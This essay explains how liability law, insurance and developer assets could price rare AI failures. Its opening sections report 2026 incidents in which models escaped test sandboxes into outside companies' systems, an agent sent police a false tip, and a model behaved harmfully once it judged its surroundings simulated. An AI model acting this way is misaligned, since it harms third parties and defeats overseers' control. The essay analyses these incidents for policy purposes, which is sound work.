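# How Liability, Insurance, Warranties and Bonds Put a Price on Rare AI Failures

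## Why rare AI failures cost almost nothing until they happen

Liability law, insurance, warranties and performance bonds all make people pay for the risks they create. A court orders a driver to compensate the cyclist he hit, an insurer charges a driver with a bad record more each year, and a builder who abandons a job forfeits a deposit. Legal scholars and insurers now propose to use the same institutions for artificial intelligence, including for systems that work well for years and then fail once, causing enormous harm. Competition between sellers gets rid of products that annoy people daily, but it does little about a product that goes badly wrong once in a century, because hardly any customer ever experiences the failure.

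### The break-ins of 2026

A series of incidents in 2026 showed such failures on a small scale. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The models were taking a test of their hacking ability and, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), had weaker safeguards than the company's products.

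Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed its own test records. Among 141,006 runs, it found three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside organisations, and it disclosed them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta made a similar disclosure in early August. In the same week, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, announced that agents in its own tests had acted against real people and organisations (Ortutay, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). On September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

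The damage was modest. Google said its three companies suffered none, and the most serious impact Anthropic identified in July was access to a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both called the incidents warning shots, because the next models will be able to do more.

Ordinary use had given little sign of any of this, since several odd conditions had to coincide. In Anthropic's cases, the company had instructed the model to attack a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, had left the connection open. (Irregular also ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models strayed.) The commercial product's safeguards were off. In the gravest case, the exercise also could not be solved within its intended bounds, so a model that kept trying could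 only go outside them. OpenAI's models found their own way onto the internet, but unsolved tasks mattered there too. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another, without permission, during the incident.

### Dispositions that seldom show

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. The company judged the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. It also admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, because it had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic then built such an exercise. Claude Mythos 5, the model from the gravest incident, did something severely harmful in 82% of 150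 simulated runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%.

Those percentages come from tests in which an automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour, and the models acted harmfully only after concluding that at least some of what they met was fake, which it was. Anthropic does not know how often the same conditions arise in real use. An AI system's disposition is what it tends to do in a given kind of situation, whether or not that situation has arisen yet. The same disposition can therefore lead to harmful behaviour at a rate of 82% in one contrived situation and very little in daily work. A rarely expressed disposition appears only in unusual or high-stakes situations.

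How often anyone sees the behaviour depends on how often the situation comes up, multiplied by how often the system misbehaves when it does. Suppose the dangerous situation turns up in one job out of ten million. A system that misbehaves in it 82% of the time will do so about once in 12 million jobs. A customer who gives it a thousand jobs a day would wait about 33 years, on average, to see it.

Safeguards lower the figure further. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in its test can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. This is good for customers, but it also means they learn even less about the underlying model. Safeguards can also miss failures. When Anthropic replayed its three main incidents against one of its product safeguards, the safeguard would have blocked two of them.

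A single reassuring observation is also weak evidence. In July Anthropic took some comfort from its most recent model having stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. By September its researchers had re-run that model many times from the same point, and it backed off in only about 5.5% of the re-runs. Google similarly says that Gemini stopped once it had determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and it does not regard the episode as misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions). Google may be right, but Anthropic also began by describing its incidents as closer to an operational failure, and it changed its mind after repeating the situations and studying them.

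### Who feels the cost

Anthropic's assessment also describes a choice between a safer system and a more pleasant one. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on deliberately impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure and stopping. The second skipped those exercises and was penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on safety tests, though the difference was within the variation Anthropic usually saw between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version. It now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned, and says it will not accept this kind of compromise with more powerful models.

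Everyone involved cared about safety, but everyone who tried the model noticed its usability every day, while the difference in disposition was hard to distinguish from noise. Selection pressure is how much a trait makes an AI system more or less likely to be kept, bought or copied. As a rough rule, the pressure against a bad trait equals how often the trait shows multiplied by its cost each time, counting only costs that fall on whoever chooses the system.

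Suppose an AI system asks a needless question in one session out of ten, over 100 million sessions a year, and each question is as bad for the user as losing 30 cents. The harm totals $3 million a year, and it all falls on customers, who will complain or leave. Now suppose another system has a 1 in 200 chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage to strangers. That averages $5 million a year, none of which falls on customers.

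This kind of harm to strangers is called third-party harm because it falls on someone who is neither the seller nor the buyer of the AI system, as it did on Hugging Face in July. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who writes on AI liability, contrasts this with toasters. The people a toaster would burn are usually its buyers, so they want a safe one, and manufacturers have reason to pay for serious testing. Weil argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that much of the risk from advanced AI falls on people who never agreed to it, so customer demand is too weak a signal to developers.

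The 2026 incidents did cost developers something. OpenAI paused training on its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost. Failures can also damage a developer's reputation, but only once they come to light. The fourth Anthropic incident happened in January and nobody at the company knew of it until August, so it put no pressure on anyone for seven months.

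### Systems A and B

In an invented example, two AI systems, A and B, do the same job. B earns its developer $2 million a year more than A, perhaps because it keeps working longer on hard tasks. Either system could cause a $1 billion loss to third parties, with a yearly probability of 1 in 2,000 for A and 1 in 200 for B. The expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, which gives the yearly average over a very long run.

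| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly earnings | none | $2 million |
| Yearly chance of a $1 billion loss to third parties | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Expected loss per year | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Chance of ten years without a failure | 99.5% | 95.1% |

B's expected loss exceeds A's by $4.5 million a year and its extra earnings are only $2 million, so society is better off with A by $2.5 million a year. (This treats the $2 million as new value. If B merely takes it from a competitor, the case for A is stronger.)

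For the developer, B brings in an extra $20 million over ten years, with a 95% chance that nothing goes wrong. The chance of at least one failure does not reach 50% until about year 138. Customers also learn very little from years without a failure. Someone who initially thought a system was equally likely to be like A or like B would, after ten such years, put the chance of A at 51%.

A loss that is unlikely for any one developer can be very likely across a whole market. If 100 developers each run their own version of B, and their failures are independent, together they earn an extra $200 million a year and impose an expected loss of $500 million a year on other people. After ten years, about 95 of them have caused no such loss and are $20 million ahead of where A would have put them, so investors back them and newcomers imitate them. Yet the chance that at least one of the 100 has caused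 a billion-dollar loss is above 99%, compared with 39% if all of them had chosen A. A careful developer who chose A because of this risk would have fallen behind competitors over the decade.

Nobody can say with confidence whether any system now on sale resembles B, but insurers and researchers report that the risk of rare failures is not being priced. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe the risk from AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, as "largely unpriced and invisible". They also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025.

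### What a price has to do

A developer that expected to pay the whole $1 billion itself, and planned far enough ahead, would pick A on its own, since saving $4.5 million a year is better than earning $2 million. Real developers fall short of this in several ways. For a price to change their choice, five conditions must all hold.

1. The harm becomes a legal bill. Somebody must owe the victims the $1 billion, most directly under strict liability, where the injurer pays even if it was careful. There must also be a victim who knows. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

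2. Someone can pay the bill. Weil points out that the largest harms AI might cause greatly exceed what AI companies would fetch in liquidation, and that court judgments above that value deter nothing. A firm worth $100 million can lose $100 million, whether its victims lost that much or ten times more.

3. The charge comes before the harm. In theory a rich and patient developer could do without this, because it would count a distant bill at its full expected value today. In practice the people who choose B will probably have left long before the failure, and rivals who ignore the bill grow faster in the meantime. A yearly insurance premium falls due in the quiet years too.

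4. The charge differs between A and B. A flat levy of $3 million on each system would raise money for victims and leave B's advantage exactly where it was; the difference in the charge has to exceed the $2 million that B earns. Somebody must therefore be able to tell the systems apart before either fails. This may be the hardest condition to meet. Anthropic had complete access to both versions of its own model, and the tests it had at the time could not clearly separate them. Weil's answer is that insurers can price what they can observe, such as evaluation results and how widely a system is in use, and charge more where the evidence is murky.

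5. The charge reaches whoever can change or replace the system. The 2026 break-ins had two causes in most cases, a contractor's badly sealed test environment and a model that pressed on regardless. A charge that fell on the contractor would buy better seals and leave the model as it was. The developer can retrain the model. A deployer, meaning a company that uses a developer's model in its own product or business, usually cannot, though it can switch to another supplier if the price tells it which one is safer.

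## Liability rules that turn harm into a bill

Whether an AI developer must pay for harm its system causes depends mostly on tort law, which lets courts order those who injure others to pay. In principle, it covers harm to third parties as well as customers. Courts apply two main rules. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it took reasonable care.

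### How much care is worth paying for

In the 1980s, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard model for comparing the two rules. A firm spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of care minimizes their sum, x + p(x)h. At that level, −p′(x)h = 1, meaning that the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm.

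In the earlier example, a developer gave up $2 million a year by choosing System A over System B, which counts as its spending on care. The table adds an invented System C, which costs the developer $6 million a year and cuts the chance of a $1 billion loss to 1 in 10,000. The table's figures are in millions of dollars a year, and its last column assumes that courts require $2 million of care.

| System | Care, x | Expected loss, p(x)h | Society's total cost | Developer's cost, no liability | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence |
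|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 6 | 6.1 | 6 |

Society does best with A. C is safer, but its extra $4 million of care prevents only $0.4 million of expected harm. With no liability, the developer picks B, which costs it nothing. Under strict liability, the developer's costs equal society's in every row, so it picks A, and the court doesn't have to work out the right level of care. A negligence rule also leads the developer to pick A, as long as the court sets the required level of care correctly.

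Even then, the careful developer of A pays $2 million and the remaining $0.5 million of expected harm stays with the victims, so the developer has no reason to limit how widely it uses the system. Suppose a new line of work for A would earn $0.3 million a year and add $0.5 million of expected harm, leaving society $0.2 million worse off. The developer would turn the work down under strict liability but take it under negligence, because a careful developer owes nothing under that rule.

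In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. Courts ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts in AI cases to examine how a developer tested its model, but not whether the developer should have released a system it poorly understood.

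### Failures nobody knew to test for

The figures in the negligence column also hold only if the court knows what the $2 million of care would have achieved. Suppose nobody in the industry knows how to detect B's disposition, so nobody tests for it. After the $1 billion loss, the victims' lawyers can't find anything a reasonable developer would have done differently. The developer's expected cost for B drops from $5 million to zero, so it picks B.

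Anthropic's incidents show how this could happen. A victim suing in July would have had to persuade a court that a reasonable developer would have run an exercise with no permitted solution, which Anthropic itself had never done. Now that Anthropic has published results from one, a developer that skips it next year will have a weaker defence. Negligence law may therefore make developers pay for the second failure of a given kind but not the first, which is tolerable only if the first does little harm.

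The victim would have had one better argument, that Anthropic had already trained a more cautious version of Mythos 5 and could have released it as a precaution. Anthropic could reply that its tests had found little difference between the two versions, and a jury would have to decide whether that was a good enough reason not to release the more cautious one.

In negligence cases, American courts look at reasonable practice and not merely common practice, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), so voluntary AI safety standards already carry legal weight. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts usually treat a failure to follow such standards as strong evidence of negligence. They typically treat obeying regulations as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care.

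Negligence does not reward developers for finding new precautions. Under strict liability, A's developer expects to pay $0.5 million a year, so a new test that halved the chance of failure would save it $0.25 million a year. Under negligence, a developer that already meets the standard gains nothing from the same test and may even lose from it. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that companies may avoid investigating or documenting risks, because a victim's lawyers could later use the records against them. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects, at a time when society relies on developers to discover these risks.

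Strict liability also has a weakness, because its effect depends on the developer's estimate of p(x). If B's developer believes the chance of disaster is 1 in 5,000 a year, it expects a bill of $0.2 million and sees no reason to give up $2 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it. The companies that release models most eagerly may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and if a disposition is rarely expressed, years without an incident won't correct their estimates.

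### What a victim has to prove

Under both negligence and product liability, the victim has to prove damage and show that the defendant caused it. A negligence claim also requires proof of fault, and a product liability claim requires proof that the product was defective.

A victim's first obstacle is finding out that an AI system was involved. If a thief uses one to steal a customer's bank login, she may never know. Hugging Face noticed its break-in and contacted the FBI, but OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). In October Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the authorities months after the events.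 The White House then ordered developers to disclose known incidents of this kind, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026). The order should help victims find out when an AI system was involved.

The damage must also be of a kind that the law covers. Tort law's general duty of care protects people's bodies and property but gives more limited protection against other losses, so a company that loses sales finds it harder to get compensation than a person who is injured. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, has sued Google for $110 million, blaming false AI-generated search results for $24 million of lost sales in 2024 (Riedenstein 2025, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*).

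The defendant can then blame somebody else, which is easy when failures are rare. A rarely expressed disposition appears only when somebody creates an unusual situation, as when a user gives a strange instruction or a deployer connects the model to something it shouldn't reach. Anthropic could blame its break-ins partly on its contractor. If a model failed in the same way at a customer's office, the developer would point to a million other customers who had used it without trouble.

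When a third party misuses a product, American courts often ask whether the harm was foreseeable. Misuse that the developer couldn't have foreseen generally breaks the chain of causation. Public warnings about dangerous AI, including the developers' own, make misuse easier to foresee and so help victims. But courts can apply foreseeability flexibly, and some have shielded gun makers from liability for misuse that was plainly foreseeable. Weil thinks that a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability if someone got around its safeguards to run a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards wouldn't hold. After a victim wins, contracts between developers and deployers can shift the cost from one to the other.

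### Tigers, dynamite and frontier AI

American courts already apply strict liability to activities they call abnormally dangerous. A person who keeps a pet tiger or blasts rock with dynamite pays for the resulting injuries, however careful they were. These activities are uncommon and create serious risks that reasonable care can't remove. Weil argues that training and deploying frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, should also count as abnormally dangerous.

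He argues that because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, a developer can follow every best practice and still release something dangerous. A negligence rule would excuse that developer. The developer might need to hold the model back until methods improve, but it will consider doing so only if it expects to pay for any harm, however careful it was. Developers also know more about their models than any regulator, and liability for the full harm gives them a reason to use that knowledge.

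In an earlier article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) goes beyond the choice of liability rule and asks courts to take a broad view of which harms are foreseeable, so that a developer wouldn't escape liability just because the chain of events was odd. Because a company can't pay for harm beyond its means, he would also add punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation for the victim's loss, when a small accident reveals a much larger danger.

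The 2026 break-ins brought the idea new supporters. Porcaro argued in late July that advanced AI poses a risk to digital infrastructure that developers can't fully remove, and that American law already has a category for such activities. By October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

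Judges would weigh several factors in deciding whether developing frontier models is an abnormally dangerous activity. Two factors favor that label: only a handful of companies develop these models, and careful development still leaves some risk. But the models are also useful, and courts count an activity's value to society against the label. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts rarely extend the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and typically refuse to apply the doctrine to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it or otherwise given up control.

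That last rule probably matters most for models that developers release for anyone to download. A model that runs on its developer's own computers is more like a tiger kept in its owner's garden. The models in the 2026 tests had not been sold to anyone. The doctrine therefore fits accidents during development better than it fits most harm from finished products.

### Should tort law lead or fill gaps?

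Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that strict liability has advantages but want tort law to play a supporting role, filling gaps until governments set rules for AI that apply before harm occurs. Lawsuits can take years or decades, and most settle before a judge says what the law requires. Harm spread thinly over many people rarely reaches court. Juries may struggle with the technical evidence, and the experts who could help them often have close ties to the companies involved.

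Another concern is that strict liability could discourage innovation, because AI developers create benefits that they can't charge for. Suppose a system earns its developer $2 million a year, gives other people $10 million of free benefits and does $3 million of expected harm. Society gains $9 million, but under strict liability the developer loses $1 million and withdraws the system. Under negligence, a careful developer doesn't have to pay for the harm, so it keeps the system running.

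Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that governments should pay for such benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, because excusing developers from paying for accidents rewards the harmful and the harmless alike. This is right in principle, but it requires governments to measure and reward the benefits about as reliably as courts charge for the harms. He is more convincing on delay, arguing that companies change their behaviour when they expect to have to pay, and that a legislature could create that expectation before the first case. He also thinks that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what care was reasonable.

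Supporters of regulation and supporters of strict liability disagree most about who knows enough to prevent harm. A regulator can require every developer to run a test, which catches careless companies that the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't move. But it can only require tests that somebody has thought of, and nobody has thought of tests for the hardest rare failures. Strict liability doesn't depend on an outsider knowing how to prevent harm, though it does need developers to take their own risks seriously. Regulation therefore seems better for known dangers, and strict liability somewhat better for unknown ones. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that liability can't reach harms caused indirectly through a long chain of events, such as when a developer's published research pushes competitors to rush, and that it does little to restrain governments.

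Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University who works on the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, objects to strict liability on different grounds. Many accident victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. Strict liability would make AI companies buy insurance against the same injuries, and customers would pay for it through higher prices. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld 2026) concludes that strict liability could leave people worse off even if it prevents some accidents.

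Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI failures cause $10 million of injuries a year, all covered by the victims' health insurance. Strict liability adds a second layer of insurance, for liability claims. It prevents $1 million of injuries a year, but the added insurance costs $4 million a year in lawyers, claims handling and profit, so people are $3 million a year worse off.

Strict liability that moved a developer from B to A would save society $2.5 million a year, so Geistfeld's objection succeeds only if the running costs of the extra insurance exceed that. They could, because insuring a rare $1 billion loss costs much more than the expected loss. Still, his argument is strongest for frequent, ordinary injuries, where victims usually have insurance and the safety gains may be small.

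### European law from December 9

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, classifies software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products that companies put on the EU market from December 9, 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. The first printed version left out products launched on December 9, so the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start one day earlier.

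Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law, and not all will be ready. The law firm Covington (2025) found in a survey updated in June 2026 that Hungary had adopted its law and nine other countries had published bills. Germany's parliament passed its version in early October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's parliament still had no government bill to consider on December 4, as Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

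A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, or that the law requires. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets help:

- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence.
- If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. It does the same if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.
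- If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can then try to disprove it.

The company also can't reduce its liability to the victim by contract or by showing that a third party contributed to the damage. A deployer that sells an AI agent under its own name counts as a manufacturer, and the developer of the model inside can be liable alongside it. But the developer isn't liable if the defect came from the deployer's design or instructions. The deployer may then have to pay for the harm even though it can't retrain the model.

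The Directive's most important exception for rarely expressed dispositions is the development risk defence. A company owes nothing if it proves that the defect could not have been discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For a disposition that nobody knew how to test for, this makes strict liability work much like negligence, and the company may again owe nothing for the first failure of a new kind. Covington lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out.

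The defence depends on what science could discover at the time, so a developer can't plead ignorance of a published test. The relevant time includes the period in which the manufacturer still controls the product, and being able to update it counts as control. A company that keeps selling and updating a model may therefore have to keep up with new test methods after release.

The Directive compensates only individual people, and only for death, injury, damage to non-professional property and loss of non-professional data. It does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves the customer to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The 2026 break-ins would have led to almost no compensation under these rules, because the victims were organisations and the data belonged to them. A company is also not liable if it never put the product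 on the market or into service, which will often be the case for a model still in testing.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims with fault-based claims, which the Product Liability Directive leaves to national law. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and one of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants the rules to cover testing and development. The centre-right replied that the EU already has enough rules in its AI Act, according to Stanciuc.

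### American law: a small penalty and many lawsuits

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards but creates no new liability for harm. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that focused more on liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. For System B, which has a 1 in 200 yearly chance of such a loss, the average penalty is at most $5,000 a year, compared with $2 million of extra earnings. Schwarcz and Wolff still approve of the focus on reporting, because they doubt that liability would make many AI systems safer. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in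 *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

Two Senate bills from 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal product liability law. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from certain lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish information about how the systems work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also proposes limiting liability, by shielding developers who earn a safety certificate from liability for customers' misuse.

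Without such a law, state courts have to fit AI into older categories. Lawsuits over the 2026 break-ins have reached these courts. OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains unsettled, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. On November 16, California also sued OpenAI, alleging that poor safeguards had let its agents escape (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *California sued OpenAI*).

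Cases about chatbots and their users are further along. They matter for rarer failures because they test whether AI software is a product, which can decide whether a victim has to prove carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that courts had mostly said it was not, unless it was part of a physical object. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida took a different view in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide, brought the suit, and the judge let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The ruling decided only that the case could continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

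Many more claims have followed. *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (CBS News) reports a mother's allegation that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide. In *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Law360), parents say the chatbot drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept their daughter alive. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco on October 16. These are allegations, and a settlement like Garcia's would leave the legal question open.

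Even plaintiffs who win may not be paid. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Kahn, and people with unpaid claims against it will have to seek payment alongside its other creditors.

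## Developers that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Character.AI's bankruptcy is bad for the families with claims against it, but the prospect of bankruptcy also changes how companies behave beforehand. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay what a court could award. Such a company has less reason to avoid liability.

### What a company stands to lose

J. S. Summers analysed the problem in a 1983 article about the "disappearing defendant". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) worked out how being unable to pay for harm affects the care people take, the risky activities they engage in and the insurance they buy. In one of its examples, an electric utility with $100 million of assets may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the most it can lose is $100 million.

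Under strict liability, a company that can pay for all the harm it causes minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company whose assets y are smaller than h can pay only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y. It stops spending on care when −p′(x)y = 1, the point at which one more dollar of care would reduce its own expected payments by one dollar. If h is five times y, that extra dollar would reduce expected harm by five dollars.

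Choosing System A over System B costs the developer $2 million a year and makes a $1 billion loss ten times less likely. The table shows what a strictly liable developer expects to pay, in millions of dollars a year.

| Developer's assets | Expected bill with A | Expected bill with B | Saved by choosing A | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | B |
| 444 | 0.22 | 2.22 | 2 | Either |
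| 600 | 0.3 | 3 | 2.7 | A |
| 1,000 or more | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | A |

A developer with $200 million saves $0.9 million by choosing A but gives up $2 million, so it picks B. It would make the right choice, A, only if its assets exceeded about $444 million, a little under half of the full $1 billion.

The same developer also takes on too much risky work. Suppose B would earn the developer $3 million a year after every cost except liability. The developer expects to pay $1 million for accidents, so it goes ahead, although the expected harm to other people is $5 million.

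Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence than under strict liability. If courts require the $2 million of care, a developer that chooses A owes nothing, so it prefers A once its assets exceed $400 million, compared with $444 million under strict liability. This assumes a court could recognise choosing B as careless, which is doubtful when nobody knew how to test for B's disposition.

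Economists have often used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof" as synonyms. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who can't pay from injurers who aren't caught. An AI developer can be both. If victims trace only half of all failures to the developer, even a developer with $1 billion saves just $2.25 million by choosing A, which is barely more than the cost of A.

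Having little money can also lead a company to take more care. T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on precautions even if it had saved it. If a company has a 50% chance of ruin, each dollar of care costs its owners only 50 cents on average, so in theory it could spend too much on care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this effect is smaller for rarer accidents. With a 1 in 200 chance of ruin, a dollar of care costs 99.5 cents, and the $444 million threshold falls by only about $0.2 million.

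### Bills that arrive after the company has gone

A developer's assets today may not help a victim who sues in ten years. Suppose a developer has the full $1 billion, but claims arrive ten years after a failure, and companies like it have a 10% chance of closing each year. The chance that it still exists when a claim arrives is 35%. Its expected saving from choosing A drops from $4.5 million a year to about $1.6 million, so it picks B.

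Such delays are plausible with AI. An agent could write a flaw into widely used software, and thieves could discover it years later. By then, the agent's developer might have closed or sold its best assets to another company.

A company can also give dangerous work to a small contractor or subsidiary with few assets. If something goes wrong, the smaller firm goes bankrupt, and the larger company's assets usually stay out of reach. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for signs of this with hazards such as toxic substances, which can make people ill long after exposure. They compared how the number of small corporations changed between 1967 and 1980 in more and less hazardous American industries, and estimated that the wish to escape liability had raised the national total by roughly 20%.

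The evidence is indirect. Industries differ in many ways besides their hazards, and specialist contractors may do dangerous work better or more cheaply. The estimate also looks high, given that so many small corporations are shops, restaurants and offices. The data end before firms could respond to Superfund, the law that makes companies pay to clean up old toxic waste, because Congress passed it only in December 1980. Research on Texas oil drillers offers a cleaner comparison because they had to start posting bonds on a known date.

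Nobody has done a similar study of AI companies, but they would find it easier to shift the risk than a chemical manufacturer would. A new company can rent or download a powerful model and put it to work with hardly any assets of its own. Some contracts instead shift more of the cost of harm to a company that can pay it. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no upper limit.

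### Could AI developers pay $20 billion?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, tested the leading developers' finances from around mid-2025 against a sudden $20 billion liability. He chose that figure because he thinks it is about the most that one company could insure commercially.

| Developer | Finances | Could it pay $20 billion? |
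|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Net assets in the hundreds of billions each | Yes |
| OpenAI | $3.7 billion of revenue in 2024, an estimated $5 billion loss, $300 billion valuation | Only if investors put in more |
| xAI | $100 million of annualised revenue, $80 billion valuation, backing from Elon Musk | More likely than the other start-ups |
| Anthropic | About $2 billion of annualised revenue, roughly $60 billion valuation | Probably not, unless it raised more |
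| Mistral, Cohere, Scale AI, Imbue | Revenue from under $10 million to about $0.9 billion | Probably not |

A developer's valuation is a poor guide to what victims could collect, since it would fall as soon as investors heard about the disaster. Victims couldn't count on Musk's fortune either, because shareholders don't normally owe their company's debts. He would have to choose to put in more money, unless a court made an exception.

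Trout's assessment of Anthropic is now out of date. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz explains that this came from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose, and that its cash flow was positive. A $20 billion judgment would take about 15% of its cash.

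Anthropic could still fail to pay for a larger disaster, and it has other large obligations, including roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power. Suppose, with invented figures, that victims won $200 billion and the suppliers claimed another $200 billion for broken contracts. If they shared the $131 billion in proportion to their claims, the victims would receive about a third of what they were owed, compared with about two thirds if the suppliers had no claims.

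Insurance would add little to a developer's ability to pay. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. $300 million is only 1.5% of $20 billion. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers. The company could afford the rest, so a $1 billion loss like the one in the example would not make it judgment-proof.

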